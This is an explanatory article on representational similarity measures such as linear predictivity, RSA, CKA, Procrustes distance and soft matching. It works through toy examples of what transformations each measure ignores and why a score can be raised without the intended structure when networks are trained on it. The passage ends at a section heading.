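# What representational similarity measures ignore, and how that matters when networks are trained on them

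## Comparing two representations, and training on the comparison

A representational similarity measure scores how similarly two systems respond to the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or one of each. Neuroscientists use these measures to judge which network best models a brain area, and machine learning researchers use them to compare the internal representations of networks trained in different ways. Some researchers also train a network to raise its score. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, survey this work across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and treat measuring similarity and increasing it as separate objectives. A measure that is good enough for comparing systems can fail when used for training, in large part because it ignores some of the differences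 between them.

### The table of responses

Every comparison starts with a table of responses. To make one, researchers show n inputs, such as photographs, to a network or brain and record how each of d units in a layer or brain area responds to each input. A unit is one artificial neuron, one recorded brain cell or site, or one voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan). The resulting table, with n rows and d columns, is the representation, and the n inputs are the probe inputs. Each row contains all d units' responses to one input, and each column contains one unit's responses to all n inputs, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning.

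Tables of real recordings are large. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area late in visual processing. They cover 3,200 images and 168 sites, and each entry is an average over 50 presentations. Responses that unfold over time fit the same format. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) stack monkey recordings with 72 experimental conditions and 15 time bins into 1,080 rows.

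The rows of the two tables correspond because both systems saw the same photographs in the same order, but the columns do not. One table may have 168 columns and the other 2,048. Even when the widths agree, the units have no shared order, so unit 17 in one network has no special tie to unit 17 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

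A toy case makes this concrete. Here are the responses of three invented networks, A, B and C, to four animals:

| Probe input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Bear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Frog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elephant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In network A, unit A1 tracks size and A2 tracks fur. In network B, B1 tracks fur, B2 tracks size, and B3 duplicates B1. The correlation between A1 and B1 is zero, as is the correlation between A2 and B2, and there is no A3 to compare with B3. Comparing the networks column by column therefore finds nothing in common, even though both hold the same information.

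### What it means to ignore a transformation

A useful measure therefore has to give the same score however someone shuffles the columns. Most measures ignore a good deal more than that.

Two street maps of the same town can be identical except that one has north at the top and the other has south. If you lay one over the other, nearly every street is out of place, but the ruler distance from the church to the bridge is the same on both. Comparing distances ignores rotation, so it works for finding the length of a walk but not for checking which direction is at the top.

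*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines invariance formally. A measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for all tables R and R′ and all transformations φ and φ′ in the group. The full set of transformations that leave a measure's score unchanged is its invariance class. Measures that ignore more are more permissive, or less strict. Two tables that differ only by a transformation in the class get the score of a perfect match, however many probe inputs are added.

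Which transformations a similarity measure should ignore depends on the case. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating the representations makes that axis lose its meaning, so a measure that ignores rotation would miss a difference that matters.

The argument about strictness mostly concerns five measures. Linear predictivity ignores the most differences between representations, soft matching ignores the fewest, and CKA (centered kernel alignment), RSA (representational similarity analysis) and Procrustes distance lie between them. Researchers use many others. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over 30 methods in use, and Cloos and colleagues have gathered about 100 variants from 14 software packages. The organizers of a hackathon at CCN (2025), a computational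 neuroscience conference, saw little consensus on which measure best identifies similarity between systems.

### Turning the score into a training target

Write s for the score, scaled so that 1 means a perfect match. A researcher who wants a network to resemble some target adds the shortfall to whatever the network already has to minimize:

loss = task loss + λ(1 − s)

The task loss is the usual penalty for errors such as misclassifying photographs. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the similarity score s counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. When λ is positive, the similarity score becomes a training target. At λ = 1, for example, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by 0.3, as much as cutting the task loss from 0.5 to 0.2.

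The network processes a batch of probe inputs for which the target's responses are already recorded. The training program builds the network's table for that batch, computes s against the target's table, and works out how a small change in each weight would change s. This last step requires a score that varies smoothly with the responses, which not every measure produces. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that RSA with a rank correlation is not differentiable, so it can only be used to describe networks, while RSA with a Pearson correlation can also be used to train them.

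Some studies use the same measure both to compare representations and to train networks. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), two networks play a game in which a speaker describes an image and a listener has to identify it. The researchers use RSA to check how far the networks' representations have drifted from the images, then add RSA to the loss to keep the messages about what the images show.

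The first term doesn't have to be an ordinary task either. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts with a network that predicts one person's brain responses to photographs, then fine-tunes a copy of it. The first term of the loss keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. The second moves the copy's similarities among roughly 9,000 images, some 40 million pairs, toward an estimate of how similar people find those images.

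Researchers train networks to match brain representations mainly in the hope that the networks will generalize better. Vision networks can be very accurate and still fail on images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool them, and they often get different images wrong than people do. If primates are robust partly because of how their brains represent images, a network that copies the representation might gain some of that robustness. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, using recordings from six macaques. They got gains, but these did not extend to object categories missing from the recordings.

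A second hope is that networks will learn more human-like concepts and group things roughly as people do. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe work that adjusts vision networks to match people's choices of the odd one out among three images, partly to improve learning from few examples. They also suggest that human-like representations might help align a model's values, at least as groundwork for more targeted methods.

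*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relation between a network's similarity to humans and how well it learns from few examples, with networks at either extreme doing better than those in the middle. This result comes from comparing different networks, so it does not prove that a single network would follow the same curve during training. If it did, training a network with very un-human representations to be modestly more human-like could make it worse at learning from few examples.

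### Four things "shared structure" can mean

These hopes all depend on a high score meaning that the network has picked up the target's structure. But "structure" can mean at least four things, and in the toy networks they don't always occur together.

The least demanding test is whether two systems have the same linearly decodable information, meaning that a weighted sum of either system's units can recover whatever a weighted sum of the other's can. Networks A, B and C all pass this test, since size and fur can be recovered this way from each.

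A and B still differ in which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart. In A, the mouse is 2 away from both the frog and the bear. In B, it is still 2 away from the bear but 2.8 away from the frog, because two units now register fur. Sucholutsky and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to one signal and 1% to another, and a second system reverses the shares. The two systems are identical by linear regression but very dissimilar by RSA. Both results are valid, because regression measures what the systems represent, while RSA measures how much of the activity each signal accounts for.

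The distances between the four animals are the same in C as in A, but the single units are tuned differently. C1 responds to size and fur together, and no unit in C tracks either one alone. Whether this matters depends on whether individual units mean anything, and there is evidence that some do in brains. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes directions of response, such as selectivity for faces, places or food, that appear consistently across people. A rotated copy of such a brain area would keep every distance between images but could lose its face-selective units.

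Two networks can also be alike in computation, meaning that they take the same steps from input to output. A network D could have a table equal to A's in every entry, but a "fur" unit that actually responds to grass, because the mouse and the bear happened to stand on grass in the photographs. Detecting this difference would take another photograph, such as one of a bear on concrete. The same problem arises outside toy examples. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that shape and texture go together so closely in natural photographs that a comparison can hide how far people and networks rely on different ones. Williams argues in The Transmitter that similarity scores matter only insofar as they point toward computational mechanisms. Williams draws an analogy with the kidney, where the thickness of the inner region was worth measuring across species because it helped biologists work out how the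 organ concentrates urine.

The first three meanings are nested. If every unit in one system has an exact counterpart in the other, all the distances match, and if all the distances match, so do the linear readouts, at least on the probe inputs. None of the three guarantees that the computation matches.

Gaming here means reaching a high score without the structure the score was meant to indicate, whether or not anything intends it. Suppose the target is A and training produces B, with perfect linear predictivity. This result is a success for a researcher who wanted size and fur to be recoverable, but the same network and score count as gaming if the researcher wanted the network to represent the same animals as similar. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make a related point about brain models in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, where they say that the choice of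 measure encodes which features of "brain-likeness" the researcher cares about.

### Observing a score and optimizing it

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* evaluates networks that were not trained on the macaque recordings from 168 sites. The researchers measured the score after training, and a fairly blunt measure can be useful then. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures and found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA were very good at telling trained networks from untrained ones.

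Plausibly, this works because the networks people compare have been trained to recognize objects, which makes them a narrow selection of all possible networks. Within that selection, a high score can go along with properties that the measure doesn't check. But observation is still limited. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that networks with drastically different designs and training now match neural data about equally well, especially when the comparison includes a flexible fitted map.

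When the score is part of the loss, training moves the weights toward whatever raises s most easily, which can include tables that no ordinary training run would produce. A gain of 0.1 counts the same whether it comes from the target's structure or from a quirk of the measure. If the network's table differs from the target only by a transformation the measure ignores, the score provides no gradient toward the target. Cloos and colleagues optimized a table of random numbers directly, without a network, until its score was close to 1. For some measures, the resulting table still lacked task information that the brain recordings contained.

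Training also doesn't usually reach a perfect match, since the task term can favor a different representation. So it matters which features of the target raise the score early in training, as well as which features the measure ignores at s = 1.

The choice of probe inputs can also make a comparison misleading. *Dogs aren't Cars* shows that when the inputs span many categories, CKA mostly reflects both networks' ability to tell the categories apart. The networks that matched most closely were the lowest-capacity ones tested. Restricting the images to dog breeds exposed disagreements that the broad set had hidden. Someone comparing finished networks can rerun the comparison with dogs. But when a network is trained to match a target on the broad set, most of its score comes from separating dogs from cars, so training does little to make it arrange the breeds as the target does.

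The usual safeguard is to test on data not used in training. Sucholutsky and colleagues consider this essential, because a flexible enough network can probably map almost any table onto any other. They also want researchers to use few training examples or to keep the weights close to their starting values. These precautions guard against a network merely memorizing the target's table, but not against a mismatch that the measure ignores. As long as network B's units kept tracking size and fur, B would still predict A perfectly for a thousand new animals while putting the mouse too far from the frog.

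## What each measure computes and what it ignores

A score's formula determines which mismatches it can miss. Let X and Y be the two systems' tables of responses. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean so that a unit's average response doesn't affect the score, and the formulas below assume they have. For any matrix A, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

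The measures are computed mostly from two products of the tables. XXᵀ, the Gram matrix, has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of the responses to two inputs. XᵀY has one row per unit of X and one column per unit of Y, and each entry measures how strongly a unit of X and a unit of Y vary together.

Brain recordings vary from one presentation of an image to the next. A table of average responses discards that variation, so no measure computed from it can compare the noise in two systems. In *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built 99 toy networks with the same average responses (up to a rotation) but different noise. CKA, RSA and other standard measures failed to recover the differences between them.

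A small example is enough to show how the measures differ. Call the four inputs a, b, c and d. The original network has two units, x1 and x2, and there are four altered versions of it:

| Version | Responses of each unit to a, b, c, d |
|---|---|
| Original | x1 = (1, −1, 0, 0); x2 = (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Swapped | x2; x1 |
| Rotated by 45° | (x1 + x2)/√2; (x2 − x1)/√2 |
| Tripled | 3x1; x2 |
| Duplicated | x1; x1; x2 |

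### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity is the score of a regression. Each unit of the target Y gets its own weighted sum of the units in X, and the fitting program picks the table of weights W that makes ‖Y − XW‖² as small as possible. The score is the share of the target's variance that the fit recovers:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

If you multiply X by any invertible matrix M, multiplying the weights by the inverse of M gives the same predictions. The score therefore ignores every invertible linear map of the predictor, including rotations, stretches and shears. It depends only on which response patterns the fit can build as weighted sums of X's columns. All four altered versions predict the original perfectly. For example, x1 is a third of the first unit in the tripled version. In the rotated version, it is the first unit minus the second, all divided by √2.

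This freedom applies only to the predictor. Suppose X contains only x1 and the target contains x1 and x2. The fit recovers all of x1 and none of x2, so R² = 2/4 = 0.5. If the target contains 3x1 and x2 instead, R² rises to 18/20 = 0.9, although the fit still recovers none of x2. R² also depends on the direction of prediction. Predicting x1 alone from both units gives an R² of 1.

Some studies give every target unit equal weight, regardless of its variance. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) fit an ordinary least squares regression, correlate each target unit's predicted and actual responses on held-out inputs, and average the correlations.

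When recordings are noisy and there are many predictors, researchers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights by minimizing ‖Y − XW‖² + κ‖W‖². For a fixed κ, ridge regression still ignores rotations of the predictor, because rotating the weights doesn't change their total size, but stretching the predictor can change the score. With κ = 2, the original predicts itself with an R² of only 0.75, since the penalty shrinks each prediction to half its proper size. The tripled version predicts the original with an R² of 0.87, because a unit with larger responses needs a smaller weight.

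In practice κ is rarely fixed in advance. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) predicted human brain scans from vision networks, using 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for choosing the penalty κ from eight values between 0.0001 and 10,000, and 20% for the final score. Tuning κ like this makes up for a change in the overall size of the responses, but not for a change in the size of one unit's responses relative to another's.

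Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the symmetric counterpart of linear predictivity. It fits a linear map to each table so that the two results correlate as strongly as possible. Its score doesn't change if either table is transformed by an invertible linear map.

### RSA

RSA computes the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two lists of distances, so it doesn't need to fit a map between the systems. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes this as a choice of two functions, an inner one that compares inputs within a system and an outer one that compares the resulting lists. RSA is therefore a family of measures, and as Klabunde and colleagues point out, the inner function determines which transformations the score ignores.

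Take squared Euclidean distance as the inner function and Pearson correlation as the outer one. The four inputs form six pairs:

| Version | ab | ac | ad | bc | bd | cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, swapped or rotated | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tripled | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Duplicated | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Rotation doesn't change any of the distances, so the rotated version scores 1. For the tripled version, we subtract each list's mean (2.67 and 13.33) from its entries and multiply the remainders pair by pair. The products sum to 26.67 and the squared remainders sum to 5.33 and 645.33, so the correlation is 26.67/√(5.33 × 645.33) = 0.455. The same steps give 0.775 for the duplicated version.

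This version of RSA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. The classic version uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances, so it also ignores any other change that preserves that order. On the same lists, Spearman's correlation with the original is 0.980 for the duplicated version and exactly 0 for the tripled version. In the original, ab and cd tie for the largest distance. In the tripled version, ab is the largest and cd the smallest, so ab raises the correlation and cd lowers it by the same amount.

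Another common inner function is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two inputs' response patterns, taken across units. Wu and colleagues use it and describe their RSA as invariant to rotations and reflections, which isn't quite right, because the correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average. In the rotated version of the toy network, both units respond equally to input c, so c's pattern has no variation and its correlation with any other pattern is undefined, although it is well defined in the original network.

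### CKA

CKA compares Gram matrices instead of distances. Write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ for the Gram matrices of the two centered tables, and tr for the sum of the diagonal entries. Linear CKA is:

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) × tr(L²)) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between two Gram matrices. If you write each matrix as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine between the lists. A rotation Q has no effect because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and the cosine's denominator removes uniform scaling. CKA also ignores shifts and reflections. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a nonlinear kernel, which changes what counts as a close pair of inputs.

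For the tripled version, XᵀY has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 18 and 2. The score is 40/(√8 × √328) = 0.781. For the duplicated version, the numerator is 12 and the denominator is √8 × √20, so the score is 0.949.

These numbers differ a lot from RSA's 0.455 and 0.775, although the two methods are close relatives. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. The argument is short. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

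Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Here Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down each column. Subtracting the row and column means from the table of squared distances therefore removes both terms and leaves the centered Gram matrix multiplied by −2. This factor is the same for both systems, so it cancels in the cosine. Squared-distance RSA with this centering and a cosine comparison is exactly linear CKA.

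In the toy network, the cosine between the raw distance lists is 0.837 for the tripled version and 0.965 for the duplicated one. Centering the distance tables first lowers these to 0.781 and 0.949, the same values CKA gives. Pearson correlation isn't equivalent to this centering, because it subtracts a single overall mean instead of a mean for each row and column.

Leaving out the centering also inflates low scores. All the distances are positive, so the similarity between two uncentered lists is always above zero. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about 1/3. Williams adds that no arrangement of three points in the plane gives a lower uncentered score. The equivalence doesn't cover rank-based RSA, which Williams sets aside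 as hard to analyze.

### Procrustes distance and NBS

Procrustes distance does fit a map, but only a rigid one. It turns one cloud of responses until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that is left:

Procrustes distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. Reflections have to be included, since swapping two units is a reflection. If one table has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference. No trial and error is needed to find the best Q, because a standard matrix factorization of XᵀY, the singular value decomposition, gives it directly. The factorization also produces a list of singular values, which are the strengths of the shared variation along matched directions. Writing nuc for their sum, the distance becomes:

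Procrustes distance = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(XᵀY))

For the tripled version, the singular values are 6 and 2, so the distance is √(4 + 20 − 16) = 2.83. In this form, scale counts: doubling every response of one network moves it away from the other. Dividing by the sizes of the tables removes scale and gives a score between 0 and 1:

NBS = nuc(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖)

The tripled version scores 8/√(4 × 20) = 0.894. For the duplicated version, the singular values are 2.83 and 2, so the score is 4.83/√(4 × 6) = 0.986. Like CKA, NBS ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

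Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) came from a separate line of work that never mentions rotations and computes the score from the two Gram matrices alone. Its numerator is fidelity, which physicists use to tell quantum states apart. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) proved that the numerator equals nuc(XᵀY), and therefore that NBS is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, the smallest angle between the two tables that any rotation can achieve. The angle is 26.6° for the tripled version and 9.7° for the duplicated one.

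Because of this result, a researcher can read NBS either as the outcome of the best alignment or as a comparison of how each system relates the inputs to one another. The result also links Procrustes distance to RSA when the match is perfect, because two systems have the same table of distances if and only if the Procrustes distance between them is zero.

### Soft matching

Soft matching does not allow units to be mixed. When two networks have the same width, it finds the best one-to-one pairing of their units. When the widths differ, some units have to share partners, and Khosla and Williams treat this as an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from suppliers to customers.

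Say X has p units and Y has q. Each unit of X supplies 1/p of the goods, and each unit of Y must receive 1/q. A plan F lists how much goes from each unit of X to each unit of Y, with no negative amounts. The cost of moving goods from unit xᵢ to unit yⱼ is the squared distance between their columns, so two units with the same tuning trade for free. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest total cost:

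distance = √(min over F of Σ Fᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

A second form replaces costs with correlations and looks for the highest total:

score = max over F of Σ Fᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

When p = q, at least one best plan pairs each unit with exactly one unit in the other representation, so the score is the average correlation across these pairs. In the rotated version, every unit has a correlation of either 0.707 or −0.707 with every original unit. The best pairing therefore gives 0.707, while the other four measures give 1.

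In the duplicated version, x1 supplies half the goods, and its two copies together need two thirds. All of x1's half goes to its copies at a correlation of 1. x2 sends one third of the goods to its counterpart, also at a correlation of 1, and must send its remaining sixth to a copy of x1, where the correlation is 0. The score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833.

Soft matching requires every unit to take a full share in the matching, which prevents a wide network from scoring as similar to everything. A simpler method matches each unit of X to its best partner in Y and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams compare the two methods on a pair of three-unit networks and a six-unit network containing all the units of both. The simpler method scores each small network as a perfect match to the large one, even though the small networks are uncorrelated with each other. Soft matching scores each match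 at 0.5.

On centered tables, the soft matching distance ignores only the order of the units and copying every unit the same number of times. The correlation score also ignores each unit's scale, because correlating two columns removes their sizes. The tripled version therefore has a correlation score of 1, even though its soft matching distance from the original is 2. Neither measure ignores a change of sign. Replacing x1 with −x1 lowers the correlation score from 1 to 0, while CKA and Procrustes ignore the change because it is a reflection.

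### When a score is also a distance

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, put several of these measures into one framework. First apply a fixed preprocessing step φ, such as centering. Then choose a set G of transformations to ignore, and measure the gap that remains after the best one:

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)T‖

They proved that d is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, whenever G meets two conditions. First, G must be a group, meaning that it contains the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of each of its transformations, and the result of applying any two of them in sequence. Second, every transformation in G must be an isometry, meaning that applying it to two tables leaves the distance between them unchanged.

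Symmetry follows from the two conditions together. Suppose T is the transformation that brings Y closest to X. Applying the inverse of T to both the moved Y and X returns Y to its original position and moves X instead. The gap between them stays the same because the inverse is an isometry. So the smallest gap from moving X is no larger than the smallest gap from moving Y. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that the two gaps are equal.

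The framework gives one-to-one matching when G is the set of permutations, and Procrustes distance when G is the set of rotations and reflections. It also gives CCA if φ first whitens each table, which means stretching it until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Whitening removes everything an invertible linear map can do except a rotation, and the Procrustes step then removes the rotation. Williams and colleagues also use partial whitening to interpolate between Procrustes and CCA. This helps with real data, where some directions have almost no variance and full whitening would magnify their noise.

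Linear predictivity fails both the group condition and the isometry condition. Some of the linear maps it allows have no inverse, such as one that multiplies a unit by zero. Allowing only invertible maps would satisfy the group condition but not the isometry condition, because multiplying two networks' activations by 0.1 also multiplies the distance between them by 0.1. Because linear predictivity fails these conditions, R² depends on which network is used to predict the other.

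Angular Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a training target are also close to each other. If each comes within 10° of the same brain area, they are within 20° of each other, and the NBS between them is at least 0.94. Linear predictivity gives no such guarantee. Suppose the target is x1 alone, one network contains x1 and x2, and another contains x1 and x3, where all three variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Both networks predict the target perfectly, but each predicts only half of the other's variance.

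The angle whose cosine is NBS satisfies the triangle inequality. A loss with the term λ(1 − s), where s is NBS, instead uses one minus the cosine, which can violate it. For three networks spaced 30° apart along an arc, one minus the cosine is 0.13 for each neighboring pair and 0.50 for the two ends, which is more than both steps added together. Williams and colleagues compared 48 mouse brain regions responding to a film and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality in this way, as did about a tenth of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks. RSA with rank correlation violated it for 14 of the mouse pairs. CKA is also a cosine, so its angle is a metric. Using one minus the cosine instead of the angle doesn't change which networks count as a perfect match, but it matters when clustering networks by their scores.

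### How much freedom each measure allows

The number of free parameters in each kind of map gives a rough idea of how much a measure can ignore. For two layers of 512 units, a linear map has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, all of them free. A rotation is also a 512 × 512 matrix, but its columns must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, which leaves 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 free parameters. A permutation has none, because although 512 units can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, an ordering can't be adjusted by a small amount.

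Every invertible linear map combines a rotation (or reflection) with a stretch along perpendicular axes. Specifying the stretch takes 131,328 numbers, which is the difference between the two larger counts. Linear predictivity ignores both the rotation and the stretch. CKA, Procrustes and Euclidean RSA ignore the rotation and at most one number from the stretch, the overall scale.

A measure that allows more freedom in fitting one representation to another also needs more probe inputs. With 512 predictor units and 512 or fewer inputs, ordinary regression can usually reproduce any target table exactly, even one full of random numbers. A rotation can't, because it has to preserve the distances between inputs. When Williams and colleagues increased the number of inputs, the measures that ignore more needed more of them before their values stabilized.

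The layout of the table matters as much as the formula. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across an image and produces a grid of positions, each with a set of channels. For a layer with an 8 × 8 grid and 512 channels, treating every channel at every position as a separate unit gives 32,768 columns. A rotation of these columns has about 537 million free numbers and can mix the top left of an image with the bottom right, so a network with a scrambled spatial layout still counts as a perfect match for the original. If each position is instead treated as an additional row, the table keeps 512 columns. Rotations can then mix only channels, and they have 130,816 free numbers. Williams and colleagues found that the measured value was still rising after 10,000 test images in the version with more columns, but settled sooner in the version with fewer.

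### Why the measures don't form a ladder

It is tempting to rank the measures from permissive to strict and expect the scores to fall at each step. The toy network's scores don't follow that pattern. RSA here uses squared Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, and soft matching uses the correlation score:

| Version compared with the original | Linear predictivity | RSA | CKA | NBS | Soft matching |
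|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Tripled | 1 | 0.455 | 0.781 | 0.894 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.833 |

Measures that use the same R² formula and differ only in which maps the fit may use can be ordered from strictest to most permissive. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that enlarging the set of allowed maps never lowers the score. In all 12,459 pairs of layers they tested from 58 trained networks, an unrestricted linear fit scored at least as high as a rotation with scaling, which scored at least as high as a rotation alone. The order runs from permutations to rotations to linear maps because each set contains the one before it.

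The measures people use also differ in how they normalize. Soft matching's correlation score is 1 for the tripled version, while CKA's is 0.781. For the rotated version, CKA gives the higher score. Soft matching is therefore stricter than CKA in its distance form, which registers both changes, but not in its correlation form.

Duplication creates a different problem because it changes the number of units. Copying x1 adds no new information for a regression, so linear predictivity stays at 1. But it doubles the variance that x1 contributes to every distance and inner product, so RSA, CKA and NBS all fall. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives this effect in general for CKA. Copying x1 also increases the share of units with its tuning, so soft matching falls too. If every unit is copied the same number of times, all five scores stay at 1. RSA, CKA, NBS and soft matching therefore respond to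 changes in the proportions of units, and researchers disagree about whether such a change should count as a difference between two networks.

### The same invariances with different scores

CKA and NBS ignore exactly the same transformations if both use centered tables, but CKA gives the tripled version a score of 0.781 and NBS gives it 0.894. Measures with the same invariance class can therefore differ in how quickly their scores drop for imperfect matches.

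Tripling x1 in the toy network leaves its two directions of response aligned with the original's and changes only the amount of variance along them. When the directions are aligned, CKA is the cosine between the two networks' lists of variances, and NBS is the cosine between their lists of standard deviations. The original has equal variance along both directions, so both of its lists are (1, 1). The tripled version has variances in the ratio (9, 1) and standard deviations in the ratio (3, 1), which gives a CKA of 0.781 and an NBS of 0.894. Squaring the standard deviations increases the relative weight of the largest direction, so CKA depends less than NBS on directions with little variance.

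How far apart can the two scores be? Harvey and colleagues compared them on randomly generated matrices and found that they can differ by a factor of two or three. They also derived limits on the gap, which depend on r, the number of independent directions in each representation (taken here to be equal):

CKA / r ≤ NBS² ≤ r × CKA

When r = 1, the bound makes NBS² equal to CKA. At r = 512, it barely constrains NBS, since a CKA of 0.9 guarantees only that NBS is above 0.04.

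On ordinary trained networks, the measures seem to agree much more closely than these limits require. Almudévar and Ortega compared CKA and RSA on fully connected networks with the R² of the best rotation and scaling, a score closely related to NBS. The pairs of scores lay close to a common trend (R² of 0.94 for CKA and 0.91 for RSA). Rankings of such networks after training might therefore be similar under any of these measures, but the agreement may not hold for networks trained on one of the scores.

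Harvey and colleagues raise a related concern about training on CKA. CKA treats Gram matrices as points in ordinary flat space, but not every point in that space is a valid Gram matrix. Extending a straight line from one Gram matrix past another can lead to a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no set of responses could produce. The geometry behind NBS doesn't have this problem. Harvey and colleagues say that whether the flat geometry is good enough has to be settled case by case, and they don't conclude that NBS is always better.

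The two measures can rank networks differently by their similarity to a target. Suppose the target has variances of 9 and 1 along two directions. One network has variances of 9 and 0 along those directions, so it lacks the second direction. Another has variances of 9 and 4, so it has both directions but too much variance along the second. CKA gives the first network a higher score than the second (0.994 to 0.953), while NBS gives the second a higher score (0.965 to 0.949).

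## The case for strict measures

Khosla, Williams and their collaborators think the popular measures ignore too much. Khosla and Williams offer this as a possible explanation for two awkward findings about vision. Networks that learn to recognize objects predict activity in the ventral stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. But they also predict activity in the dorsal and lateral streams, which neuroscientists associate with guiding movement and understanding other people's actions. And vision transformers, which let every part of an image exchange information with every other part, predict brain responses as well as convolutional networks do, although only convolutional networks were inspired by biology. Object recognition may really explain all three streams, and network design may make no difference. Or linear predictivity may be so permissive that any competent vision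 network scores well.

### How many representations share the top score

The general argument for strictness has four steps:

1. A measure gives a perfect score to every table that the transformations it ignores could turn into the target.
2. If another measure ignores all of those transformations and more besides, it gives a perfect score to all of those tables and to others as well.
3. A perfect score on the more permissive measure therefore rules out fewer representations.
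4. Some of the representations it fails to rule out differ from the target in ways that matter for the researcher's purpose, so the score is weaker evidence that the network has what the researcher wanted.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definition of an invariance class. Step 4 is a premise, and whether it holds depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a researcher who only wants to know whether size and fur can be recovered from a network loses nothing by ignoring rotations.

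The same reasoning applies, less cleanly, to scores below 1. CKA stays at 1 when the two-unit toy network is rotated by any angle. Soft matching's correlation score equals the cosine of the angle when that is positive and zero otherwise, so only about one rotation in seven scores 0.9 or more. A rotation of 512 uncorrelated units has about 130,000 free parameters, and a random one would almost never score that high.

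A high score is stronger evidence that a network has the relevant structure when networks without that structure rarely score high. Suppose every network with the structure scores above 0.9 on both a permissive and a strict measure, while 90% of networks without it do so on the permissive measure and 10% on the strict one. A score above 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a network has the structure by about 1.1 on the permissive measure and by 10 on the strict one. But a strict measure can lose much of this advantage if it also penalizes irrelevant differences. If only 20% of the networks with the structure score above 0.9 on it, the multiplier drops from 10 to 2.

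### Why the tuning of single units might matter

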